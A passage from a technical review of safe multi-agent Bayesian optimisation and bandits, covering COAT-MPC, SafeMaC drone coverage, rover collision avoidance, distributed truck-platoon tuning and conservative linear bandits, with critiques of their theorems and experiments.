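*Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues, 2025) uses the operators to tune a model racing car. The car's controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, and two weights determine how closely the car follows the middle of the track. No trial may exceed a set lap time. The algorithm, COAT-MPC, needs no graph and no return check, because the weights can change freely between laps. It targets the setting with the highest upper bound in the optimistic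 set. If that setting is not certified, it tests the closest certified one whose interval is at least ε wide.

On a 1:28-scale car, COAT-MPC finished after about 22 trials on average and broke the limit once in three runs (1.5% of trials). SafeOpt used all 70 trials in every run and broke the limit an average of 5.3 times per run (7.6% of trials). Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues suggest that errors in the car's position estimate may have caused COAT-MPC's violation. In five simulated runs, COAT-MPC never broke the limit, while SafeOpt broke it an average of 1.8 times per run.

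SafeMaC's theorem also removes the size of the reachable set from the bound on the number of trials. The squared interval widths at the settings tried in n trials add up to at most C₁β_nγ_n, where β_n is the square of the multiplier and C₁ is the same constant as in SafeOpt's theorem. If the car only tries settings whose intervals are at least ε wide, each trial adds at least ε² to this sum, so there can be at most C₁β_nγ_n/ε² trials. With the numbers from the truck example, which has six reachable gains, the bound falls from 480,000 rounds to about 69,000. The reduction is much greater on a map with hundreds of cells.

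### Covering a region of unknown density

Prajapat and colleagues place N agents on a map that consists of a finite set V of cells. Each cell v has a density ρ(v), such as the number of gorilla nests there. Agent i covers all cells within a certain range of its position, and these form its disc D_i. The value of an arrangement X is

F(X) = (1/|V|) · Σ_i Σ_{v in D_i⁻} ρ(v),

where D_i⁻ is the part of agent i's disc that agents 1 to i − 1 do not cover, so overlapping discs do not count a cell twice.

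Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard even if the density is known, so there is no known efficient exact method. The usual substitute is the greedy method, which places agents one at a time, each where it adds the most covered density. For example, a row of six cells might have densities 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2, with two drones that each cover their own cell and its neighbours. The greedy method puts the first drone on cell 3, which covers 8. The second drone can then add at most 4, for a total of 12, while drones on cells 2 and 5 would cover all 14.

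The greedy method cannot do much worse than this, because the coverage function is submodular, meaning that an additional agent adds less the more the team already covers. Suppose the best arrangement is worth F* and the agents placed so far cover F. Adding all N agents of the best arrangement would close the gap F* − F, so at least one of them would close at least 1/N of it alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After N placements, at most (1 − 1/N)^N of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best value, and at least 70% for a team of three. The argument requires a density that is never negative.

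If the density is unknown, the agents have to learn it as they go. Prajapat and colleagues first solve this problem without hazards, using the algorithm MaCOpt. It fits a GP to the density readings and runs the greedy method on the upper confidence bounds. A drone at the centre of its disc measures the density only in its own cell, but its contribution depends on the whole disc. MaCOpt therefore sends each drone to the cell with the widest confidence interval in its part of the disc. It stops when the interval widths at these cells sum to at most a tolerance ε_ρ.

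The regret of MaCOpt is the amount by which its arrangements fall short of 1 − 1/e times the best value, added up over T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

√(8 C_D N T β_T γ_{NT} / ln(1 + N/σ²)),

where C_D is the largest fraction of the map that one disc can cover. For common smooth kernels this grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall tends to zero. In a test on real nest data without storms, MaCOpt achieved up to 25% more coverage than a version that measured only at the centres of the discs. That version got stuck in a poor arrangement because it never learnt what the rest of the discs contained.

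### One shared map and a certified set for each drone

SafeMaC adds a constraint q(v) ≥ 0 that depends only on the cell v. The team keeps one GP for the hazard and one for the density, and updates both with every drone's readings. The multipliers use γ_{Nt}, as described earlier. All drones therefore share the same confidence intervals for the hazard.

The drones share confidence intervals but not the sets of cells they may enter. Two drones may start on opposite sides of a storm, and a cell that is safe on the far side is no use to a drone that cannot reach it. Each drone i therefore has its own pessimistic and optimistic sets, which it updates with GoOSE's operators and the shared intervals. The pessimistic set should start with only that drone's position. The published pseudocode instead starts every drone's set with the positions of all the drones, which could put cells beyond a storm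 into a drone's certified set.

Prajapat and colleagues assume that drones can reverse every move, so a drone can return safely along any safe path it took in. Their appendix therefore drops the return check and keeps only GoOSE's outward formula, which permits paths through unsafe cells. This isn't a problem on an open grid if the drones certify cells with L. When a cell passes the test, the cells on a direct route to it from the cell that certified it also pass, because they are closer to that cell. If the drones certify cells from the GP intervals alone, as in GoOSE's experiments, a certified cell could be cut off from the rest, so the team has to check separately that a certified path leads there.

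SafeMaC groups the drones into batches so that drones that cannot reach each other's regions do not divide the map between them. For each drone it takes the union of the pessimistic and optimistic sets, and drones whose unions overlap belong to the same batch. Both sets are needed because the optimistic set leaves out cells whose upper bound is below ε_q, the tolerance for the hazard, even if they are already certified. At the start every optimistic set is the whole map, so there is one batch. If the drones find that a storm divides the map, the batch splits, and the greedy method places the drones on each side separately.

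### Alternating between density and safety

SafeMaC first places the discs with the greedy method, as if every cell in the optimistic sets were safe. Its next step depends on how uncertain the density estimates are inside the discs.

If the intervals for the density are still too wide, each drone's goal is the cell in its part of the disc where the density is most uncertain. The drones fly to their goals and measure the density only if all the goals are certified. Otherwise, the drones with uncertified goals measure the hazard at certified cells that could help certify those goals, as in GoOSE.

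Once the density inside the discs is known well enough, each drone turns to the undecided cells in its disc, which are those in its optimistic set but not in its pessimistic set. Its goal is the undecided cell where the hazard is most uncertain. The drones measure the hazard until no undecided cells remain in the discs. If this changes the shape of the region that might be safe, SafeMaC places the discs again, and the drones may have to go back to measuring density. The search ends when the density in the discs is known to within the tolerance and the discs contain no undecided cells.

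Suppose a dense cluster of nests lies behind a ridge where the weather is uncertain. The greedy method places a disc over the cluster, and a drone measures the hazard along the way to find out whether it can cross the ridge. If it can't, the cluster drops out of the optimistic set and the disc moves elsewhere. The drones investigate the weather over parts of the reserve with few nests only if doing so helps them reach a better part.

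Because the team may have to stop early, SafeMaC also computes another arrangement using only certified cells and the lower bounds on the density. It keeps the arrangement with the highest value calculated this way so far, so it can always recommend one whose true value is at least the calculated value.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that q and ρ have RKHS norms of at most B_q and B_ρ, that q is Lipschitz with constant L_q, and that every drone starts in a safe cell. It makes two claims:

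- With probability at least 1 − δ, q(v) ≥ 0 at every cell along every drone's path.
- After at most t_q* + t_ρ* rounds, the arrangement X_t satisfies

Σ_B F(X_t^B; R̄_0) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · Σ_B F(X_*^B; R̄_{ε_q}) − ε_ρ.

The probability in the first claim covers the whole team and the whole search, so the total risk does not grow with team size.

In the second claim, the sums run over the batches, and X_*^B is the best arrangement for the drones in batch B. R̄_{ε_q} is the region that these drones could certify if they knew the hazard to within ε_q everywhere they can go, and R̄_0 is the region they could certify with perfect knowledge. The benchmark therefore leaves out nests that lie behind a storm, even if the weather over them is fine. The factor 1 − 1/e comes from the greedy method and would remain even if the drones knew the whole map. The other tolerance, ε_ρ, measured in units of coverage,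 limits the loss from not knowing the density exactly.

The number of rounds has one part for the hazard and one for the density. Here β^q and β^ρ are the squares of the two multipliers. The limit t_q* is the smallest integer t with

t / (β_t^q γ_{Nt}^q) ≥ C · |R̄_0| / ε_q², where C = 8 / ln(1 + σ_q⁻²),

and t_ρ* is the smallest integer t with

t / (β_t^ρ γ_{Nt}^ρ) ≥ 8 C_D² N² / (ln(1 + N σ_ρ⁻²) · ε_ρ²).

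The product C_D · N is at least the fraction of the map that the whole team can cover. For three drones on a 30 × 30 grid, each covering the 61 cells within five moves, C_D · N is about 0.2. The earlier figures for three agents after 100 rounds were a multiplier of 7.8 and γ = 19. If both stayed constant, then with a noise variance of 0.001, ε_q = 0.1 and ε_ρ = 0.05, t_ρ* would be about 19,000 rounds and t_q* about 120 million.

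Most of the 120 million comes from the factor |R̄_0|, which can be as large as 900 here. The counting argument behind COAT-MPC also applies to SafeMaC, because its drones measure the hazard only in cells whose intervals are wider than ε_q. Each round of hazard measurements therefore uses up at least ε_q² of the total, and about 130,000 rounds are enough.

The figure for the density is too low for the algorithm as published. The proof multiplies the sum of the interval widths by C_D before comparing it with ε_ρ, but the stopping rule in the pseudocode omits C_D. The pseudocode's rule is therefore stricter and can take 1/C_D² times as long to satisfy, or about four million rounds in the example. An implementation can include C_D in the rule and keep the coverage guarantee.

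The theorem does not divide δ between the hazard and the density, so the safety claim holds with probability 1 − δ but the coverage claim only with probability 1 − 2δ. Using δ/2 in both formulas corrects this and raises the multiplier in the example only from 7.8 to 7.9. The theorems for GoOSE and COAT-MPC also contain the factor 4σ, which is too small when the noise is low.

### How the proof extends the single-agent case

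The safety proof is nearly the same as for one drone. If the hazard's confidence intervals contain its true values, every certified cell is safe, and each drone stays in its own certified cells. The other drones enter the proof only through the shared readings. The proof that each drone eventually certifies its reachable region also follows GoOSE's, with the drones' readings counted together.

The proof for coverage is new. It has to account for two losses, one because the greedy method is not optimal and one because it uses estimated densities. If drone i loses value r_i by choosing its disc with upper bounds on the density instead of the true density, the gap to the best arrangement after i placements is at most (1 − 1/N) times the gap before placement i, plus r_i. After all N placements, the team has lost at most 1/e of the best value plus the sum of the r_i. Each r_i is at most C_D times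 the widest density interval in the drone's part of the disc, which the drone then narrows.

Another new step deals with the repeated switching between density and safety. The discs may move many times, and each time the drones may have to learn the density somewhere else. All density readings stay in the same GP, so the information from these phases adds up to at most γ_{Nt}, and the limit of t_ρ* rounds covers all the phases together. If each phase could take up to t_ρ* rounds on its own, the bound would depend on the number of phases.

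The proof has a gap where drones meet. Prajapat and colleagues state that drones in the same batch have the same reachable region because they have the same dynamics. This can fail, because whether one cell can certify another depends on the direction. Take six cells in a row, with L_q = 0.5 per cell and these values of q:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

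A drone that starts in cell 2 can certify only cells 1 and 3, because cell 3 has a value of 0.3 and a step needs 0.5. A drone that starts in cell 6 can certify cells 5 and 4, and from cell 4 it can certify cell 3. The two regions overlap in cell 3, so the drones belong to the same batch, but the first drone is never allowed to enter cell 4, even though the second has certified it. The greedy method could give the first drone a disc around cell 5, which it would never be allowed to reach, and the coverage guarantee would fail.

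This problem does not affect safety and is simple to fix. Once two drones' certified sets overlap, both can use the union, since a cell that is safe for one is safe for the other. The first drone could then fly from cell 3 to cell 4 and on to cell 6. A finer grid would also help, as in the ten-gain example.

### The experiments

Prajapat and colleagues tested SafeMaC in simulation with three agents in three environments. The first two used a 30 × 30 grid. In the synthetic environment, they drew both the density and the hazard from a GP. In the obstacle environment, the agents had to avoid blocks and could sense the distance to the nearest one. The third environment was the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary in Cameroon, on a 34 × 34 grid. There, they fitted the density to real nest counts and used cloud cover as a stand-in for dangerous weather.

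The experiments compared SafeMaC with two other methods. The two-stage method explores the whole reachable region and then runs MaCOpt inside it. PassiveMaC runs MaCOpt within the certified cells and measures the hazard only along the way, without trying to enlarge the certified set. The results are averages over 50 instances for each environment.

PassiveMaC stopped early with poor coverage because it did not explore to find a way to better areas. SafeMaC and the two-stage method reached similar coverage, but SafeMaC was up to 50% more sample-efficient. All runs ended within 300 rounds, a tiny fraction of the theorem's bound. Further tests on the nest data, with up to 15 agents and grids of up to 60 × 60 cells, showed the same pattern.

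The comparison with PassiveMaC shows that a team has to explore the hazard actively. The team need not explore all of it, however, as the comparison with the two-stage method shows. How much exploration SafeMaC saves depends on the map. If the best places to hover lie all around the edge of the safe region, it has to explore almost as much as the two-stage method. The 50 instances are also less varied than they sound, because for the sanctuary they come from ten versions that differ only in where the drones start, and for the obstacles they come from ten maps.

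The experiments provide less evidence about safety. They used a multiplier of 3 for both functions. In the example above, the theorem's formula gives 1.6 but the proof requires 7.8, so the guarantee with probability 1 − δ does not cover these runs. The reported results include coverage and sample counts but not the number of unsafe visits. In two of the environments, the density came from a GP with mean zero. Such a density can be negative, and the factor 1 − 1/e then applies only if the density is shifted first.

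A real reserve would add difficulties that the simulation leaves out. Storms move, but the theorem assumes that q stays the same throughout the search. The number of samples also does not measure flying time. SafeMaC chooses where to measure but does not plan informative routes, which Prajapat and colleagues leave to future work.

### Collisions between the drones

The constraint q(v) ≥ 0 depends on one drone's position, so it cannot prevent two drones from flying into each other. While the drones learn the density, their goals lie in separate parts of the discs and therefore in different cells. But two drones can cross paths or measure the hazard in the same cell at the same time, and both are safe under the theorem's definition.

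This omission lets the guarantee extend directly from one agent to many. The constraint is separable, so each drone can certify its next move without knowing where the others are going. A drone that misses a message with new readings can keep using its old certified set, because certified cells stay certified.

A rule that keeps the drones apart would be a coupled constraint, but a simple one, because the team already knows every drone's position and the required distance and has nothing to learn. An ordinary route planner can make one drone wait while another passes. The safety guarantee for the hazard still holds, but the coverage guarantee may not, because two drones cannot pass each other in a safe corridor one cell wide, and a drone hovering there blocks the other's way back.

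Route planning is not enough if the drones change the hazard. Air pushed down by one drone can destabilise another below it, so whether a cell is safe would depend on whether another drone is flying above it. The readings would then no longer come from one fixed function of the cell, so neither the shared GP nor the separate certificates would be justified.

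## Agents that see only their neighbours' choices

If the agents' choices interact and nobody announces them in advance, each agent has to predict what the others will do. SafeMaC's drones do not need to make these predictions.

### Predicting the other agents' moves

*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) is an early attempt at this problem. In one of its examples, rovers explore Mars without communicating. Each rover sees every rover's position and past moves, and it knows where a move leads, up to a random error. It does not know how the others choose their moves.

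A position s is individually safe if r(s) ≥ h, where r is an unknown function such as the altitude of the ground. An arrangement of rovers can also be jointly unsafe, for example if two are almost touching. All rovers know from the start which arrangements are jointly unsafe, so they only have to learn the terrain and how the others behave.

For the terrain, each rover fits a GP to r. A move has to meet two conditions. The lower bound on r, averaged over the places where the rover might land, must be at least h. The rover must also have a probability of at least τ of landing in a place from which it can return to known safe ground. Averaging makes the first condition weaker than SafeOpt's rule. With h = −0.5, a move with a 10% chance of ending in a pit where the lower bound is −5 still meets the condition if the lower bound is 1 everywhere else the rover might land. For the second condition,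 the published pseudocode requires the probability to exceed τ, which is impossible at the experiments' value of τ = 1, so an implementation has to relax this requirement.

To avoid collisions, each rover models how the others decide. It assumes that another rover switches at random between favouring moves with a high estimated long-term reward and favouring moves whose long-term reward could be high. It fits the three numbers that describe this mixture to the moves it has seen. It then makes a cautious estimate of the probability that its next move avoids every jointly unsafe arrangement, and allows the move if this probability is at least c. If no move passes all the tests, the rover takes the one with the lowest collision risk, even if the ground there may be unsafe.

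The experiments used c = 0.7, which allows a 30% chance of collision at each step. A rover that took this much risk at every step would have a 97% chance of a collision within ten steps.

Zhu and colleagues prove three theorems, none of which bounds the probability of a collision. The first gives confidence intervals for the long-term rewards if the rover has visited the same places as the rover it is modelling. The second bounds the width of these intervals, and the third bounds the computing time. Predicting a team-mate's next move requires the assumed mixture of habits to be right as well as the long-term rewards, and the three fitted numbers have no error margin. The assumption fails if two rovers both run the algorithm, because both then avoid collisions, which the modelled habits do not include.

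In the Mars simulations, one rover used the algorithm while 19 others ignored safety. Over ten runs of 20 episodes each, it was safer and collected more reward than three learners with cruder models of the other rovers. When the goal was to explore, it was much safer than a single-agent method but visited slightly fewer new places. These tests placed one careful agent among careless ones whose habits its model can represent, so they don't show how a team of careful agents would perform. Zhu and colleagues point out that the algorithm looks only one step ahead, so a rover can reach a position where a collision is unavoidable a few steps later.

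A more recent method, *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026), does have safety guarantees for agents that do not communicate. In its example, two robots move furniture together and only one knows about an obstacle. The other infers the constraint from its partner's behaviour. Both methods rely on agents watching their team-mates. A truck can't observe another truck's controller gains, and learns them only if the other truck sends them.

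### One visible setting, several scores

In Tokmak and colleagues' platoon, a truck can get different scores for the same visible gains. Their slides for a December 2025 conference illustrate this with two agents that do not communicate and a function f with f(0, 0) = 0 and f(0, 1) = 1. If agent 1 chooses 0 twice while agent 2 switches from 0 to 1, agent 1 sees a score of 0 and then 1 for the same choice.

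An ordinary GP treats this difference as noise. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, agent 1 would predict a score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The interval within two standard deviations of this prediction, 0.36 to 0.64, contains neither score that agent 1 has seen.

The hidden inputs cause the problem more than the small number of messages does. *Distributed Thompson sampling under constrained communication* (2024) proves a regret bound for agents that also exchange data only with their neighbours. The bound depends on the size of the largest group of agents who can all communicate with one another, which is two when the agents are in a row. But each of those agents can evaluate the function on its own, so it knows the complete input behind every reading. The paper also has no safety constraint.

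### Time as a stand-in for the unseen trucks

Tokmak and colleagues add the round number to each truck's inputs. Let z be a list of gains for truck i and its neighbours, and let g_i(z, t) be the score if they use z in round t while the other trucks use the gains they choose in that round. Agent 1 in the example then has g_1(0, 1) = 0 and g_1(0, 2) = 1, which no longer contradict each other. The function f stays the same throughout the search, but g_i changes from round to round as the trucks that truck i can't see change their gains.

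Each truck models its g_i with a GP whose kernel is the product of a spatial and a temporal part:

k((z, t), (z', t')) = k_S(z, z') · k_T(t, t').

The spatial part k_S is a fairly smooth Matérn kernel. The temporal part describes how the unseen trucks are expected to behave over a search of T rounds:

k_T(t, t') = k_RBF(t, t') + k_W(t, t') · k_Ma12(t, t'), with k_W(t, t') = min(t, t') · min(T − t, T − t') / T².

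Here k_RBF is the squared-exponential kernel, v₁ exp(−(t − t')²/(2ℓ₁²)), which produces smooth changes, and k_Ma12 is v₂ exp(−|t − t'|/ℓ₂), which allows abrupt ones. The weight k_W is almost zero at the start of the search, reaches 1/4 in the middle, and is zero at the end. Because k_W is a valid kernel, the whole expression is too. Simply blending the two kernels with weights that change over time would not guarantee a valid kernel.

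This shape comes from a simulation with three agents that did not communicate. One kept its parameters fixed while the other two ran safe Bayesian optimisation. The score of the agent with fixed parameters changed smoothly at the start, when the others had few choices they considered safe. It changed abruptly at about round 25, when they were exploring widely, and smoothly again as they settled down.

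Tokmak and colleagues drew random functions from k_T, and these looked similar to this score. For these draws, v₂ was ten times v₁, so the rough part made up 71% of the temporal variance in the middle of the search. In the later experiments, v₁ and v₂ are equal and its share is 20%. The slides also divide k_W by T instead of T². With T = 50, this makes the rough part 50 times larger, so anyone repeating the experiments needs to check which version the code uses.

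After round t, each truck calculates the mean and standard deviation of g_i for every z in round t + 1, interpolating between the gains it has seen and extrapolating one step ahead in time. With the temporal kernel from the platoon experiment and the same noise variance as before, agent 1 in the two-agent example now predicts 0.75 for round 3, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The two-standard-deviation interval, from 0.34 to 1.17, contains the latest score but not the first, so it would fail if agent 2 went back to 0.

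### Local safe sets and the rotating expert

Each truck then runs its own version of SafeOpt. It certifies z' for the next round if some z in its previous safe set satisfies

l_i(z, t + 1) − B · d_k(z, z') ≥ h,

where l_i is its lower confidence bound and d_k is the kernel distance. SafeOpt's step of intersecting each interval with all earlier ones drops out, as it should, because the earlier intervals describe g_i in earlier rounds.

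For a single agent, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, prove that this rule is safe with high probability, with a B that they estimate from data. Their multiplier, which comes from the same theorem as the one for the platoon, is

b_t = B + √(σ ln det(I + K_t/σ) + 2σ ln(1/δ)).

This formula is correct if the GP formulas add σ to the diagonal of K_t, but the paper's formulas add σ². With σ², the square root must be at least 1/√σ times larger, which is ten times for σ = 0.01.

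Each truck picks z, the potential maximiser or expander in its safe set with the widest confidence interval. This z lists gains for the truck's whole neighbourhood, but the truck applies only its own entry. In a row of four, truck 3 might certify the gains 5, 6 and 4 for trucks 2, 3 and 4. If truck 3 applies 6, but trucks 2 and 4 apply 4 and 6 from their own lists, the resulting combination is 4, 6, 6. This may be a combination that no truck has certified. As in the earlier example with two trucks, the result can be unsafe even if every confidence interval is correct.

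The algorithm therefore makes one truck the expert in each round. The role passes along the row from truck 1 to truck N, then back to truck 1. The expert's neighbours apply the gains from the expert's list instead of their own choices.

Tokmak and colleagues introduce this rule to improve exploration. Suppose an agent proposes choosing 0 while its neighbour chooses 1, but the neighbour keeps choosing 0. The agent then never measures this uncertain combination and may propose it again in every round. When the agent becomes the expert, the neighbour has to choose 1. The rule also lets an agent with a finer grid of candidates use that grid for its neighbours.

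The paper doesn't discuss what the rule does for safety, but it turns out to matter a lot. Suppose truck 2 is the expert. Trucks 1, 2 and 3 then drive with exactly the list z that truck 2 certified. Truck 4 drives with some gain of its own, and by definition g_2(z, t + 1) is the score with that gain. Therefore

f(a_{t+1}) = g_2(z, t + 1) ≥ l_2(z, t + 1) ≥ h,

as long as truck 2's confidence interval is valid. It makes no difference that truck 4 certified its gain for another combination, because one valid certificate for the run is enough. Without the expert, there may be no certificate that applies to the run at all.

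The expert's interval still has to allow for every truck the expert cannot see. An expert at the end of the row fixes two gains, and any other expert fixes three. In a team of three, an expert in the middle therefore controls the whole joint action. In a team of four, the expert never controls at least one truck, and in a team of eight it doesn't control five or six. Every truck takes a turn as the expert, so the intervals of all N trucks have to be valid, and each should use δ/N.

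### How much the unseen trucks may change the score

Tokmak and colleagues state no theorem about the safety of the joint action. They assume that every g_i has RKHS norm at most B under the space-time kernel. With the expert rule and a correct multiplier, this assumption would be enough to prove safety.

The confidence intervals are valid if g_i has norm at most B in every course that the search could take. Although g_i depends on the other trucks' decisions, which depend on earlier noise, the proof of the intervals uses only the function's norm, however the function came about.

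The difficulty is that nobody knows whether it does. The inequality between norm and kernel distance gives a partial check. If a truck's neighbourhood keeps the same gains from one round to the next, the unseen trucks may change the score by at most B times the kernel distance between the two rounds. The score itself may be at most B times the square root of k((z, t), (z, t)). The published parameters give these limits:

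| Experiment | B | Largest change from round 1 to 2 | Largest change from round 25 to 26 | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four and eight agents | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Platoon | 5 | 0.85 | 1.65 | 5.6 |

The change from 0 to 1 in the two-agent example is already too large for the platoon's kernel in the first two rounds, because a function that changed this much would need a norm of at least 5.9.

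The algorithm has no rule that keeps the changes within these limits. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain candidate, which can be far from the previous one. In the ten-gain example, the truck jumped from gain 1 to gain 5 between rounds 5 and 6. If a truck that the expert cannot see jumps this far, the score may change by much more than the kernel allows.

Choosing B is also circular. B has to be large enough for the unseen trucks' moves, but those moves depend on which gains the trucks certify, which in turn depends on B. A larger B makes all the trucks more cautious, so some value may be large enough for the moves that result from it, but Tokmak and colleagues do not show that such a value exists or how to find it.

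In the simulations with four and eight agents, B = 1 is the norm of the global function f under the kernel that Tokmak and colleagues used to construct it. The agents use a different spatial kernel, multiplied by the temporal one, and the norm of g_i under this product can be much larger. For the eight agents, f has a length-scale of 0.1 but the agents' kernel has a length-scale of 0.3, which corresponds to a much smoother function than f.

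### The experiments

In the first simulation, four agents each tune one parameter between 0 and 1. Tokmak and colleagues built f from 1,000 kernel bumps with random positions and weights. They set the threshold at 0.22 so that 20% of all joint actions are unsafe. Over 50 rounds, the agents improved their score and never tried an unsafe joint action, whereas 50 joint actions picked at random would include about ten unsafe ones.

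The second simulation has eight agents, a new function and a threshold of 0.11, again with 20% of joint actions unsafe. It compares the full algorithm with three variants:

- Without time as an input, the agents improved less.
- Without communication, but with time, they also improved less.
- With communication between all agents, they failed to explore.

The third result comes from the coarse grid mentioned earlier. With a budget of a million points, an agent that models three parameters can consider 100 values of each, but one that models all eight can consider only five.

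The full algorithm improved the most and stayed safe. The comparison suggests that including time helps find better parameters. It is weaker evidence that including time improves safety, because Tokmak and colleagues report that the other variants performed worse but do not report that leaving out time caused unsafe trials.

The third simulation is the platoon, with a leader speed of 30 metres per second, a target distance of 100 metres and initial gaps between 180 and 300 metres. Each run lasts 120 seconds, and each follower's gain can be between 0 and 10. After 50 runs, the gains had gone from [4, 5, 4, 5] to [6.57, 5.00, 4.44, 6.77] without a safety violation.

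The final gains are those from the run with the highest measured score. The trucks can select them without a coordinator, because they all receive the same scores and each truck only has to store its own gain from the best run. The platoon has already driven with these gains, so they need no further certificate.

What counts as a violation depends on the score. Tokmak and colleagues describe it as rewarding distances close to the target and penalising smaller gaps, but the published formula does not do this. Let m be the smallest gap during a run and D the average deviation from the target, both in metres. With a target of 100 metres, the formula is

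f = −D · m / 100,000 − (100 − m)(1 − m) / 100.

The first term is tiny. The second is positive for gaps between 1 and 100 metres and reaches 24.5 at about 50 metres. A platoon that holds exactly 100 metres throughout scores 0, so runs in which the smallest gap drops to about half the target score higher. The slides plot the platoon's scores on an axis marked up to 20, which fits this formula.

Ignoring the tiny first term, the constraint f ≥ −1 is satisfied whenever m is between 0 and 101 metres. Having no violations therefore means that no truck hit another, but two could have come within a centimetre of each other. A run also counts as unsafe if the smallest gap is 102 metres, although this is close to the target.

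The formula also conflicts with B = 5. Under the platoon's kernel, this bound limits the score to 5.6, but any run with a smallest gap between about 7 and 94 metres scores higher. A run with a smallest gap of 50 metres would require a norm of at least 22. Unless the software rescales the scores, the trucks stayed safe with confidence intervals that the theory does not support.

The evidence for the full algorithm is three searches of 50 rounds, one in each simulation. Tokmak and colleagues show how the score changed over each search and mention no repetitions with other functions, noise or starting points. A guarantee of 1 − δ applies to whole searches, so the relevant sample size is three, not 150. Even if the three were independent repetitions of one experiment, three safe searches would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure probability of up to 63% per search.

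### Routes to a guarantee

In the slides, Tokmak and colleagues say that the error from replacing f with the local functions is "not quantified here", and they leave safety guarantees to future work. They also sketch a plan. Let k be a kernel for the full joint action, and let Π(a) be what one agent sees of the joint action a, together with the round number. If a local kernel k_loc satisfies

|k(a, a') − k_loc(Π(a), Π(a'))| ≤ ε̄

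for all joint actions a and a', then confidence intervals for slightly wrong kernels could connect the local GP to f. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, provide such intervals and show that certain errors in the model make them only gradually worse.

With the inequality as stated, ε̄ cannot be small. If two joint actions a and a' differ only in a gain the agent cannot see, they look the same to the agent in any given round, so k_loc has the same value for (a, a) and (a, a'). But k is 1 for the first pair and may be close to 0 for the second, so ε̄ must be at least (1 − k(a, a'))/2. In the four-agent simulation, agent 2 cannot see agent 4. If agent 4's parameter changes from 0 to 1, k(a, a') is 0.07 and ε̄ is at least 0.46. The plan could still work if the inequality only has to hold for joint actions that the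 team might actually use in particular rounds, but this again requires a limit on how far the unseen agents move.

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, show what a proof looks like when such a limit is available. They study a single agent whose constraints change over time, and test their method on simulated gas compressors. Besides a norm bound, they assume a known number L(t) that limits how much any constraint can change between rounds t and t + 1. A setting x' passes only if, for every constraint, some x in the previous safe set satisfies

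l_t(x) − L · d(x, x') − L(t) ≥ 0.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting is then safe in every round. The safe set can shrink when the constraints change, and the algorithm stops if no certified setting is left.

A team could create such a limit by restricting its own moves. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.7 per unit of each truck's choice, and each truck may move by at most 0.1 per round. Two unseen trucks can then change the score by at most 0.14 per round, and every truck can subtract this from its lower bound. Restricting moves would slow exploration, and the theorem would still need a valid norm bound under the space-time kernel.

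Alternatively, a truck could certify only the gains that are safe whatever the other trucks do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how restrictive this can be. In its example, at most one of two agents may choose 1. Certifying each agent's choice in this way leaves only (0, 0), although (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also safe.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen, Schön and Baumann, April 2026) gives another way to avoid the norm bound. The method simulates many random functions that fit the readings and uses the lowest and highest simulated values at each point as the ends of the confidence interval. The simulated functions can contain jumps, which would suit a score that changes abruptly when an unseen truck changes its gain. In one example with 1,000 candidate settings, 674 simulated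 functions were enough for an interval that misses the true function with probability at most 10%. The algorithm tuned two gains of a real pendulum over 20 trials without a violation.

All of this concerns a single agent. The intervals are valid only if the true function comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. For a platoon, the simulation would therefore have to reproduce how the unseen trucks choose their gains, including how they react to the scores all the trucks share. In the January talk *Bayesian optimization and scenario programming for safe control parameter tuning*, Tokmak (2026) still lists safe tuning in distributed teams as future work.

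## A networked team with a proved guarantee when rewards are linear

There is no safety theorem for the truck platoon of Tokmak and colleagues, and much of the difficulty is that the trucks see only part of the joint action. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, prove a guarantee for a network whose agents also exchange readings only with their neighbours. They can do so because they assume that the reward is linear and that all agents carry out the same action in each round, which all of them know.

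*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Oftadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fashion brand that promotes one product at a time through a network of influencers. A list of d numbers, x, describes the product, and another list of d numbers, θ^i, describes the tastes of influencer i's followers. Their expected response is xᵀθ^i, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The brand wants the product with the highest average response across influencers, xᵀθ, where θ is the average of all the θ^i. Each influencer sees only noisy responses from their own followers.

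### From the Gaussian process to an ellipsoid

A linear reward is the special case of a GP with the kernel k(x, x') = xᵀx'. The RKHS norm of the function xᵀθ is then the length of θ, and S denotes the assumed limit on it. After s trials, the GP formulas reduce to

μ(x) = xᵀθ̂ and σ²(x) = λ xᵀV⁻¹x,

where V = λI + x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_sx_sᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹(x_1y_1 + … + x_sy_s). However many trials there are, V has d × d entries and θ̂ has d.

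A single set of plausible parameters now replaces the separate intervals for each x:

E = {v : (v − θ̂)ᵀ V (v − θ̂) ≤ β²}.

E is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. The lowest reward that any v in E gives to x is xᵀθ̂ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is the GP's lower bound with multiplier β/√λ. For example, suppose d = 2, λ = 0.1 and β = 1, and the team has tried only (1, 0), ten times. The ellipsoid is then long in the untried direction (0, 1), so the team knows the reward of (1, 0) to within 0.31 but the reward of (0, 1) only to within 3.16.

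### Safety relative to a baseline

The brand already has a product x_b with a known average reward r_b > 0. Every trial must satisfy

xᵀθ ≥ (1 − α) r_b,

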